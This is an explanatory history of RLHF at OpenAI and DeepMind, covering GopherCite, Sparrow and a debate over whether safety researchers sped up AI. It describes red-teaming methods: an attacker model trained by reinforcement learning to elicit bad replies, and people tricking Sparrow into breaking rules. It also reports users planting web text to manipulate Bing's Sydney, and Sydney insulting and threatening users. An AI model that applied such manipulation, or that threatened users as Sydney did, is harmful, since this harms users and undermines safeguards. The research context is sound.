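Irving had also changed his mind about summarization. OpenAI had chosen it partly because a summary seemed to depend only on the article, but he learned from later work that summaries can also draw on outside information. A good summary may explain jargon that the article leaves undefined, and one data set contained many summaries with currency conversions that their writers had looked up elsewhere. He wanted a task in which people could ask about anything and the system could find the information needed to check the answer.

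Debate, his proposal from 2018, needed the same ability. An argument between two AI systems has to end in facts that the judge can check, and there are few facts that every judge already knows. Quotations from reliable pages would add to the facts a judge can check.

Irving's role in the two projects is fairly well documented. The GopherCite paper's contribution notes list him among the five people who designed and developed the training scheme, credit him with prototyping the software that keeps quotations exact, and name him as one of two supervisors. The Sparrow paper also names him as a supervisor. Whether DeepMind would have used RLHF on language without him can only be inferred. The method was public, DeepMind's own researchers had helped invent it, and Leike's group had set out a research programme around reward modeling in 2018. OpenAI's WebGPT also came out while DeepMind was still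 working on GopherCite.

The laboratories seem to have shared ideas and published recipes, but not software. DeepMind wrote its own code for reinforcement learning on language models and used A2C, the algorithm from the 2017 Atari experiments, whereas OpenAI used PPO.

The main objection to this kind of work is that methods that let a weak human signal steer a powerful system also make AI more capable. Irving accepted this, and told Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, that the work risked accelerating progress towards artificial general intelligence. He thought people would need such methods to oversee stronger systems and had decided the risk was worth taking.

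### How GopherCite learned to quote

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) described how they trained GopherCite, which began as Gopher, DeepMind's language model with 280 billion parameters. The system sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search and fetches the top pages. The model reads from them and writes a short answer, followed by the title of a page and a passage from it. While the model writes the passage, the software allows only words that match the source exactly, so the model cannot invent a quotation.

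To avoid the cost of collecting human demonstrations, which WebGPT had needed in the thousands, DeepMind's researchers showed Gopher a few examples of the format and had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotations. Contractors picked out about 5,000 good ones. The researchers ran supervised fine-tuning on these for only 60 steps, to preserve the model's general abilities and the variety of its answers. Even without the software constraint, the largest model then copied its quotations perfectly about 75% of the time.

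The researchers showed contractors a question and two answers, each with a quotation. The contractors marked whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in conversation, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They then chose the answer they preferred or marked a tie. Only people who agreed with the researchers on 85% of a set of test preferences supplied training data. The final set contained 33,242 rated pairs.

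The reward model had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the policy. It received the question, the answer and the quotation but not the rest of the page, which was the same material the contractors saw. It learned to predict which answer people preferred and whether an answer was both plausible and supported, although extra ratings had not helped WebGPT's reward model.

For reinforcement learning, Menick and colleagues combined the reward and the KL penalty in a weighted sum:

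loss = (1 − α) × (A2C loss) + α × (KL penalty)

The A2C loss falls as the policy earns more reward, and a larger α keeps the policy closer to the fine-tuned model it started from. Dividing by 1 − α gives roughly OpenAI's formula with β = α/(1 − α), so an α of 0.1 corresponds to a β of about 0.11. The team tried successively smaller values of α, giving up some variety in the answers for a higher reward.

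The researchers ran the whole cycle, from collecting ratings to reinforcement learning, four times on short factual questions. They ran it twice more on ELI5, a set of Reddit questions that WebGPT had also used.

### How often the quotations held up

The researchers tested GopherCite on questions from Natural Questions, a collection of factual queries that people had typed into Google, and from ELI5. The table gives the share of answers that raters judged both plausible and supported.

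| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, single answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, single answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of several | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |
| Answer and evidence chosen by people | 83.5% | – |

Human feedback clearly helped. Reinforcement learning raised the share of good single answers by about 10 percentage points on both question sets, and using the reward model to choose among many answers added more. It is much less certain which combination is best, because the comparisons used only 115 questions from Natural Questions and 121 from ELI5. On Natural Questions, the gap between 80.0% and 74.8% is the difference between 92 good answers and 86. The researchers also reported results for the number of samples that had worked best in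 their own tests, which probably inflates the best results a little.

On Natural Questions, as in WebGPT, the reinforcement learning model did worse than the supervised one when the reward model chose among many answers. Menick and colleagues suggested the same cause, a loss of variety in the answers. They had also used more ELI5 questions than factual ones in reinforcement learning, and on ELI5 the resulting model stayed ahead of the supervised one.

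Raters comparing whole answers preferred GopherCite's to the human-chosen answer and evidence 49.5% of the time on Natural Questions, and to highly rated Reddit answers 42.9% of the time. Raters had preferred WebGPT's answers to Reddit's 69% of the time, but DeepMind's comparison used only questions whose top Reddit answer included a link, and those answers were better than average.

### Letting the system decline

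GopherCite could also reply "I don't know". The researchers set a minimum reward model score, and the system declined a question if its best answer scored below that minimum. When it attempted 70% of the questions, its answers were plausible and supported more than 90% of the time on Natural Questions and more than 80% of the time on ELI5.

A system that attempts all 100 of a set of factual questions with 80% accuracy gives 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. A system that attempts 70 of them with 90% accuracy gives 63 good answers and 7 bad ones. Declining the other 30 therefore avoids 13 bad answers and loses 17 good ones, which is a good trade where a wrong answer is worse than no answer. A developer could easily change this balance without retraining by moving the threshold for declining.

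The reward model's scores were a better guide to which questions to decline than the policy's own probabilities. GopherCite's score of 90% also exceeded the human score of 83.5%, but the comparison is uneven because the humans answered every question. The researchers left it to future work to test people who could also decline questions.

### Supported but false

DeepMind's announcement of GopherCite (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) shows the system answering "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoting a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer plausible and supported, although it was false. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite replied that they burn them, with a quotation about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

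Both questions came from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers on the test plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative, compared with 21.2% for plain Gopher with a standard prompt. GopherCite's answers were true less often than Gopher's (22.4% against 31.0%), but GopherCite almost always gave a definite answer, while Gopher was more often vague.

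The problem arose partly because the raters' training had not covered metaphor, satire or fiction. Their comments suggested that they knew the answers were not literally true. Menick and colleagues also identified a deeper cause. No web page states that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a system that must quote a source has nothing to support the true answer and is more likely to repeat the slogan.

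Some true claims are hard to support with quotations for other reasons. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher", the system would have to list every president's occupations. Like the WebGPT team, the researchers worried about cherry-picked evidence, such as a report of one study that several others failed to reproduce, and suggested debate as a remedy.

Filan raised a related worry with Irving, that the training rewards a model for making up an answer and then finding convincing evidence for it. Irving replied that the model had already read the page when it wrote the answer, and that a single quotation was only a first step towards a system in which opponents could respond with quotations of their own. The paper does not try to guarantee that the quotation is the reason the model gave the answer.

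### Attacking models with models

In early 2022 Irving's group also worked on finding a model's faults before users did. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, with Ethan Perez as first author, used one copy of Gopher to write questions and another to answer them. A classifier then flagged the bad answers. Irving told AXRP that the attacking model might write a million questions, and that false alarms from the classifier were acceptable because people would check whatever it flagged.

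The team then fine-tuned the attacker with the reinforcement learning code it used for human preferences, but changed the reward so that the attacker got a higher reward when the other model's answer was worse. Irving said it was "not too hard" to find failures this way. He saw the project as a primitive version of debate in which only one side learned.

### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind used people as the attackers for Sparrow, an information-seeking dialogue agent. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) adds written rules and evidence from web searches to RLHF. People judge the agent against one rule at a time.

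DeepMind drew up 23 rules from existing research on the harms of language and from conversations with experts. *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) gives examples, such as "don't make threatening statements" and "don't make hateful or insulting comments". Other rules covered harmful advice and pretending to be a person.

DeepMind gave each participant in the probing exercise one rule and asked them to trick Sparrow into breaking it. It used the resulting conversations to train a rule model, which estimates whether a reply breaks a given rule. Other participants saw several replies to the same message and chose the one they liked most, and DeepMind used their choices to train a separate preference model.

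The rules made the judgements more specific. A labeler asked which of two replies is less harmful may have to weigh insults against bad medical advice, and two careful people may weigh them differently. It is easier to judge whether a reply claims to come from a human. Anthropic had let its crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful, and turned to written principles later, in Constitutional AI.

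Evidence helped participants judge factual replies, as in GopherCite. Participants saw some replies with search results and some without, so the preference model also learned which replies need support, such as an answer to a question about the International Space Station, and which don't, such as a greeting.

Sparrow's two reward models supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. After training, they also ranked several candidate replies to each user message, and the system sent the best one. If a user asked how to hotwire a car, for example, Sparrow replied that it was trained not to give advice that could lead to breaking the law, and asked whether the user would like to know about anything else.

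### How well Sparrow followed them

Participants judged Sparrow's answers to factual questions plausible and supported by its evidence 78% of the time, compared with 61% to 71% for models that DeepMind had only prompted to behave as an assistant. As with GopherCite, this figure measures whether the evidence supported the answers, not whether they were true. DeepMind acknowledged that Sparrow still sometimes made up facts or went off topic.

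Participants who tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. The original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often, which would be about a quarter of attempts. This is a large improvement, though its size depends on how hard the participants tried. People attacking a public chatbot can make thousands of attempts and share the ones that work, as ChatGPT users did within weeks of its release.

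Sparrow also showed more bias on tests of social bias after reinforcement learning. The Sparrow paper calls these biases distributional because they appear across many replies rather than in any single one. If an agent writes a thousand stories about nurses and every nurse is a woman, no single story breaks a rule, and a participant who reads one has no reason to mark it down. InstructGPT had not reduced bias either. Judging replies one at a time, whether by rule or by preference, is a poor way to detect such patterns.

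### Four systems compared

GopherCite and WebGPT are close relatives, while Sparrow combines features of WebGPT and InstructGPT with rules of its own.

| | WebGPT | InstructGPT | GopherCite | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Paragraph-length answers to questions | Carrying out written instructions | Short answers, each with one quotation | Conversation, including factual questions |
| Human labels | Demonstrations; comparisons of two answers | Demonstrations; rankings of four to nine answers | Ratings of plausibility and support; comparisons of two answers | Choices among several replies; judgements on whether a reply broke a rule |
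| Optimization | Supervised fine-tuning, then best-of-n in the main models | Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | Supervised fine-tuning, with best-of-n and A2C | Reinforcement learning, then ranking of several replies |
| Evidence shown to labelers | Passages that the model collected while browsing | None | One exact quotation | Search results with some replies |

GopherCite read longer stretches of web pages than WebGPT did, but it could not refine its searches or combine several quotations in one answer. Menick and colleagues gave up that flexibility to measure how well the model supported each claim.

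### What Google released instead

DeepMind's announcement gave no explicit reason for keeping Sparrow from the public. It called Sparrow "a research model and proof of concept" and described its rules as preliminary. The paper said the rules needed much more work before real use. DeepMind wanted advice on them from policy makers, social scientists, ethicists and the people the rules would affect. DeepMind had also worked only in English. In January 2023, after ChatGPT's success, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told *Time* magazine that the company was considering a private test of Sparrow later that year.

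Bard, the chatbot that Google opened to the public in March 2023, ran on a version of LaMDA, a dialogue model from another part of Google. Like WebGPT, LaMDA learned from human demonstrations and chose the best of many candidate replies, but as first published it used no reinforcement learning. It gave the user only a web address, while GopherCite showed a quotation.

Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain laboratory in April 2023. The combined group, Google DeepMind, developed Gemini, the family of models that came to power Bard, which was later renamed Gemini. Irving stayed at Google DeepMind until he joined the British government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has since credited him with work on production models at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

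Google's first technical report on Gemini, from December 2023, describes the same three stages of training as the InstructGPT paper. By the time of its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, Google's safety training combined rewards from a reward model fitted to human preferences and a "critic", a language model that grades replies against written criteria. Sparrow had divided the work between two models in a similar way, but people had supplied the judgements for both.

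## Did the rise of RLHF at OpenAI depend on a few safety researchers?

Christiano, Amodei, Irving and Leike led much of OpenAI's work on human feedback between 2017 and 2022, and all four had written about the risks of advanced AI. Whether RLHF depended on them involves three questions: whether OpenAI would have developed the method without them, whether another laboratory would have, and whether products such as ChatGPT would have been much different without RLHF. The answers could differ. OpenAI might have needed Christiano to start in 2017 but still have copied the method from someone else by 2022, and a chatbot trained only by imitation might have become just as popular.

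People argued about all three questions in January and February 2023, in the comments on Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. His main opponent was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the LessWrong forum.

One participant pointed out that adding up individuals' counterfactual impacts can be misleading. If two people found a company that neither would have started alone, each one's counterfactual impact is the whole company, so the two impacts add up to twice what exists. The sum can also be too low. If Christiano and Irving would each have brought RLHF to language models without the other, removing either one changes little, while removing both might change a lot. It therefore makes more sense to ask about the group's impact than to add up individual contributions.

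### Would OpenAI have developed it without them?

The main reason to think it did is that the work took years to lead to a product. Christiano's 2017 language-model prototype was not worth scaling up, the 2019 summarizer mostly copied its source, and the method looked ready for a product only in 2020. The first model OpenAI sold that its documentation lists as trained with PPO against a reward model came out in November 2022. The team had little to sell for most of those five years, but its members' interest in safety gave them a reason to continue. Some of the same people also worked on successive projects, and four of InstructGPT's nine primary authors had worked on the summarization paper.

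Christiano accepted that the timing of RLHF depended on people like him. He wrote that his team worked on it "before it was a big deal commercially", and that others would have done so later, when it mattered. He thought the early work was useful because researchers could start sooner on the problems RLHF leaves unsolved, and because it could steer companies towards a method with an adjustable reward before they settled on cruder fixes that gave them no such control.

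Shared authorship shows who did the work, but not whether others at OpenAI would otherwise have done it. OpenAI's internal plans from 2019 and 2020 would be better evidence. The case for dependence would be weaker if people outside the safety team had proposed training GPT-3 on customers' judgements, and stronger if managers had rejected such proposals as too expensive.

Christiano named John Schulman, whose reinforcement learning team developed ChatGPT, as Manke also reports in an interview for the University of California, as a possible replacement. He wrote that Schulman would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". His reasons were that Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning, had moved to language models because of GPT-3's success and would have done so without RLHF, and had similar taste in research.

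Schulman's account supports the second reason. He told Patel that GPT-2 had not quite convinced him, and that he changed his own work and his team's only after GPT-3. But his first big project with language models was WebGPT, which Christiano and Beth Barnes had suggested. Schulman might have returned to OpenAI's earlier idea of agents that use websites anyway, but the history doesn't show what he would have done without the safety researchers around him.

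Habryka believed that Schulman was himself partly motivated by safety and would have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing obstacles to selling language models. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman co-wrote OpenAI's statement on alignment research in August 2022, but that was after WebGPT, so it is weak evidence of why he started. A record of his team's plans from 2020, before anyone suggested WebGPT, would help settle this.

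Without these safety researchers, OpenAI would probably still have reached RLHF or something close to it, but later. A team that started after GPT-3 came out in 2020 would not have had the summarization project's software, its experience with labelers or the training settings it had found by trial and error. Starting without these could easily have delayed the work by a year, though nobody has measured the effect.

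Without its safety-minded researchers, OpenAI might also have had a weaker base model to train, because Amodei and Tom Brown helped lead GPT-3 as well as co-writing the early human feedback papers. Christiano thought the most serious argument that safety researchers had done harm concerned their work on training language models, and that RLHF mattered less. But those models also relied on the transformer, which language researchers at Google invented, and on Radford's pre-training work at OpenAI, which had no connection with alignment.

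### Had other researchers found the same idea?

According to Huyen (2023), reinforcement learning and language research were developing almost independently in 2018 and used different software. If so, few people could have combined them, and a small group that did could have made a large difference. However, at least two groups outside OpenAI were combining them by 2019.

In work published in 2019, Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on recorded conversations with people. They calculated rewards afterwards from signs that a person was enjoying the conversation, such as cheerful language, rather than having people compare replies. They also penalized the chatbot for diverging from the language model it started from. Jaques had used a similar penalty in earlier work, and Ziegler and colleagues cited her papers as the precedent for their KL penalty. OpenAI therefore took an important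 part of its method from researchers outside the company.

In September 2019, the same month as Ziegler and colleagues, Florian Böhm and colleagues published a reward model trained on people's ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used it to train summarizers by reinforcement learning. People rated the results higher than summaries from supervised systems or from systems trained to maximize ROUGE. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, calls the paper by Ziegler and colleagues the "first RLHF on language models". That is fair if the term requires a large pre-trained model that writes text and is trained on people's comparisons, but under a looser definition OpenAI shares the credit.

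These two projects show that the idea was available. They are weaker evidence that someone would have scaled it up, because OpenAI's 2019 project used 60,000 comparisons for each of its main summarization models, more than twenty times as many judgements as Böhm's group had, and OpenAI's staff built much of the software. It would help to know whether either group sought money to train a much larger model on human judgements. If one did and was turned down, the obstacle was resources, which a company could have supplied.

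Google, which had more resources than OpenAI, announced its dialogue model LaMDA in 2021 and described it in a paper in January 2022. Google trained LaMDA to predict crowdworkers' judgements of whether replies were sensible, specific, interesting and safe. For each message, LaMDA wrote several replies, discarded those with low predicted safety, and sent the best of the rest. Google therefore had two of the three parts of RLHF, human judgements and a model that predicts them. It left out reinforcement learning, but OpenAI had also left it out of WebGPT's main models.

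LaMDA came from a different part of Google than Irving's group at DeepMind, but its developers could have read OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers, so it doesn't prove that Google would have developed similar methods alone. Schulman told Patel that LaMDA and its predecessor Meena were good at chat, but that their published examples were mostly for fun, with the model playing a character. He contrasted this with a model that could help him reorganize his code. On this account, Google lacked an assistant, and better training on human ratings would not have produced one unless the company had wanted to build it.

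Habryka argued that RLHF was not bound to happen, because "no other research lab focused on capabilities" had set up its own RLHF pipeline before ChatGPT. He did not count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

The claim is wrong as he stated it, if DeepMind counts as such a laboratory. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, DeepMind published GopherCite and Sparrow, both trained with its own software by reinforcement learning on human preferences. But Irving, who had run OpenAI's language team, supervised both projects. Habryka later wrote that he would be more impressed by RLHF teams that were not "directly downstream" of Christiano's involvement. DeepMind's team was not clearly independent by that standard, since three DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper with Christiano.

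DeepMind is therefore evidence that one person's departure would not have stopped the work, since Leike and his colleagues there already had a research programme on reward modeling in 2018, before Irving arrived. It is poor evidence about what would have happened without any safety researchers, because the DeepMind group was largely made up of them. A laboratory that had trained a large language model with a reward model and reinforcement learning before March 2022, and shared no staff with OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, would count strongly against Habryka's claim, but nobody in the exchange named one.

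Habryka also put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half. It was nearly two and a half years, which slightly strengthens his argument, because other laboratories had longer to build the method than he supposed.

### What Christiano and Habryka disagreed about

Christiano wrote in his post that "RLHF is just not that important to the bottom line right now." He thought imitation worked nearly as well and that other quick fixes could remove many obvious faults. Habryka replied that he was very confused by this claim so soon after ChatGPT's success, since RLHF was ChatGPT's only substantial difference from GPT-3.

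Christiano replied that the base model had also improved a great deal between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. He named three other differences that he considered much more important than RLHF. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users, while the earlier models were for developers. It had made ChatGPT far easier to try. The public had also not noticed how good GPT-3 already was or how much language models had improved since, so the surprise spread quickly. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT by supervised fine-tuning on good conversations.

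Habryka thought Christiano had misjudged RLHF's commercial importance in advance. He recalled Christiano arguing in earlier conversations that the lack of RLHF was probably not limiting sales, because otherwise more people who cared about sales would have been working on it. Habryka said he might be misremembering. He also accused RLHF's defenders of inconsistency. When they described its benefits, they said the work would probably not have happened without them, but they disputed that it was speeding up AI.

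The complaint is reasonable, because if RLHF's harms are discounted on the grounds that it would have happened anyway, its benefits should be too. Christiano answered that he had never doubted RLHF would happen, and that the value came from doing it sooner. One weakness in this answer, he said, was that the more ambitious methods RLHF was supposed to lead to did not work well with models of GPT-3's size. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and said he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to build RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods that suit smaller models.

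### The $10 billion estimate

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as about $10 billion of extra spending on AI capabilities research would have. He thought it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano first called this unreasonable, arguing that the public would have discovered the progress in language models eventually, "probably at the GPT-4 release". GPT-4 came out 104 days after ChatGPT. Later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that if GPT-4 had not caused a similar sensation, GPT-4.5 might have.

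The two then found that they meant different things by investment. Habryka's figure for total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending at companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that the total might vary by half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded:

$200 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $50 billion, and $500 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $125 billion

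So $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of the part that depended on products. Christiano said he had not realized how broad the definition was. He was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had raised total investment by 2% to 5%, the equivalent of $10 billion.

He also corrected his earlier objection that giving every important event in AI credit on this scale would add up to far more than the variation there was to explain. Independent effects partly cancel, because some raise investment and others lower it. A hundred independent factors that each raise or lower investment by $10 billion produce a typical variation of only √100 × $10 billion = $100 billion.

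Another participant thought Habryka's total was much too high. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion, and a third went to salaries of $300,000, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI, but their whole workforces were between 100,000 and 200,000. This participant guessed about $50 billion for all the major companies combined. On that total, an extra $10 billion would be a rise of 20%, so the size of ChatGPT's effect depends heavily on a number that the participants only guessed. In February, after a report that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by 50%.

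The best evidence would be the budgets that Google and Microsoft had approved for AI before November 2022, compared with what they spent afterwards.

### Days and weeks

The estimates of how much sooner powerful AI will arrive measure different things, and people have sometimes compared them as if they did not.

| Estimate | Made by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| A few days | Christiano | The effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 |
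| 1–2 weeks, or under 1 week if the rise lasts a single year | Christiano | The effect of 2–5% more investment in AI |
| 1–4 weeks | Christiano | The delay if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT |
| 8–16 weeks | Habryka | The effect of ChatGPT, including the race it may have started |

The first figure comes from a footnote that Christiano added long after the post. He called it a wild guess. He thought he was among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI progress in that period, but not the top 10, and guessed that he had sped progress up by a few tenths of a percent. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

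Habryka's figure for ChatGPT is higher for two reasons. He thought the new money would speed up AI three to five times as much as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards artificial general intelligence. He also allowed for a small chance that the race between Google and Microsoft had changed a great deal. He was at least as worried that ChatGPT would bring in more competitors and make regulation harder, effects that an estimate in weeks does not capture.

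None of the figures for ChatGPT is an estimate for RLHF, let alone for the safety researchers. To get from one to the other, two more numbers are needed:

weeks due to the researchers = T × s × q

Here T is the number of weeks by which ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward, s is the share of ChatGPT's effect that came from RLHF, and q is the chance that OpenAI would have had nothing equivalent in time without these researchers. Habryka's estimates of T average 12 weeks, and he put s at one half or more. If s is one half and q is 1, the product is 6 weeks. If q is 0.1, because somebody else would very probably have done the work, it is about four days. The disagreement over T therefore matters less than the disagreement over whether someone else would have built the method, which neither man could measure.

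Christiano told the Dwarkesh Podcast that slowing AI down now makes later progress faster, because more easy improvements are left to find. He guessed that if AI paused for a year at the time of the interview, faster progress afterward would make up half to two thirds of that year. If the same held for a four-week delay in 2022, the lasting delay would be between one and two weeks.

### Would supervised fine-tuning have been enough?

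Christiano thought someone would certainly have tried RLHF, and that if it had not spread, the most likely reason would have been that simpler alternatives worked as well.

OpenAI's research figures are evidence against his view on ordinary answers. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73.4% of the time. But the supervised model was already much better than GPT-3, and the gap may have been smaller between the models OpenAI sold. In the comments, Christiano said that comparisons he had seen between text-davinci-002, trained by supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, suggested "real but modest effects". One user said he had tested text-davinci-002 in conversation, including several small Turing tests, and found it unimpressive, while ChatGPT soon seemed clearly better. Another found ChatGPT roughly as good as text-davinci-003, but more annoying. These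 are impressions, and the models might also have differed in their training data.

Habryka mainly argued that RLHF could train a model towards a wider range of goals than supervised fine-tuning could. He thought controversial statements had been the biggest problem for earlier chatbots, and that writing examples to prevent them all would have been much more painful than using RLHF. Christiano replied that examples give developers finer control than ratings do, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their base models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

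A participant who called his own view fairly uninformed suggested a way to reconcile the two. He said that RLHF might improve good answers only a little but prevent bad ones much more effectively, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely based on its bad answers. Suppose one model answers well 70% of the time and another 60%. A user who asks five times and keeps the best answer gets at least one good answer 99.8% of the time from the first model and 99.0% from the second, and will hardly notice the difference. But if one model says something outrageous in 1 conversation out of 1,000 and the other in 1 out of 100, a million conversations with each produce 1,000 incidents from the first and 10,000 from the second, and users can publish any of them. Labelers who compare typical answers would mostly miss this gap.

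Schulman's later account falls between the two positions. Patel asked him whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. He said they could have made something "decently close" with GPT-3.5, but not with a single round of training on examples written by people. Models have difficulty matching even good examples exactly, because they may not be things the model could have written. Without reinforcement learning, developers would have needed several rounds of having people edit the model's own answers and training it on the results. He said this would have come "pretty close" to ChatGPT but would have been "non-trivial".

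He described this procedure as looking "a bit more like RL", and whether it counts as an alternative to RLHF depends on what RLHF means. In the comments on Christiano's post, one person argued that having a model write answers, rating them, training it to imitate the best and repeating the process is a type of reinforcement learning. Someone else objected that this does not train a model to aim for high reward. If the procedure counts as RLHF, supervised fine-tuning comes close to ChatGPT only by becoming a form of RLHF. If it doesn't, OpenAI could probably have built a similar product without RLHF, but it would still have needed people to judge the model's own outputs.

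A lab could answer much of this by training one copy of a base model with repeated supervised fine-tuning and another with RLHF, spending equal money and labeling time on each, and having people try hard to make both misbehave. OpenAI's published comparisons did not equalize the human work or focus on the rare failures that Habryka had in mind.

### The argument from Bing

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, internally named Sydney, to its Bing search engine. In long conversations it insulted and threatened some users. Habryka returned to the comments and said there might now be evidence. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, by supervised training on conversations. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney showed what a company gets from the next best method after a few months of work, which he considered "economically unviable". He predicted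 that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF.

The argument had weak steps besides the guess about Sydney's training. One participant who accepted that guess thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not. Habryka agreed that poor data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical. He offered to bet that, if Microsoft used more supervised training and no RLHF, Sydney's failures would still be substantially more catastrophic than ChatGPT's. Sydney could also search the web, and some users put text online for it to find to change its behaviour. ChatGPT did not have this weakness at the time, so the two products faced different attacks.

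Microsoft's first public fix was to limit each conversation to five questions, which required no new training. This supports Christiano's remark that quick fixes can remove some faults, though the limit also made the product less useful.

Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4 since its release. OpenAI had trained the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 with the methods of its main reinforcement learning effort. Schulman remembered their outputs as sometimes "pretty unhinged".

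Schulman did not say that Sydney was one of these versions, and Microsoft did not explain in its confirmation how it had fine-tuned the model. But if early versions of GPT-4 could behave wildly after training with reinforcement learning, as he described, Sydney's behaviour is not good evidence that its developers left reinforcement learning out. The Bing argument would regain its force if Microsoft published a record showing that it had used only supervised training on good data and had solved the problem by adding RLHF.

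### Later judgements

By his interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano had become slightly more critical of ChatGPT's effect. He guessed that the publicity had been bad on balance, but thought this was unclear because governments had started to prepare for AI much faster. He described making AI do what people want as one part of a "basket" of technologies that make AI useful, so progress on alignment also contributes to other harms from AI. He still thought alignment work reduced the risk of AI taking control by more than enough to justify speeding up AI development. In the footnote to his post, he continued to call RLHF "great" but said people overestimate how much it changes a system compared with the training methods developers would otherwise have used.

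Lambert has since put more weight on the difference. He teaches in a lecture that RLHF makes a model "richer and more flexible", though he says that the best performance still requires supervised fine-tuning. The RLHF Book's introductory lecture gives almost entirely practical reasons for the creation of RLHF, such as the difficulty of writing a reward by hand. Any company that wanted to sell an assistant would have had those reasons too. They explain why the method spread better than they explain why OpenAI was working on it in 2017, when the company had no assistant to sell.

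Schulman said that with full hindsight a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019, according to *John Schulman: ChatGPT Could Have Been Built in 2018*, a summary of an interview he gave after leaving for Thinking Machines. The summary is a second-hand source, and hindsight removes the hardest part of research, which is knowing what will work. But if he is right, money and computing power were not what held the field back in those years. Few people then believed that a language model could become a useful assistant, so those who did had unusual influence. They included Radford, who had no known safety motive, and Irving, who had one. After GPT-3 came out in 2020, many more people shared that belief, and any one of the early believers would have been much easier to replace.
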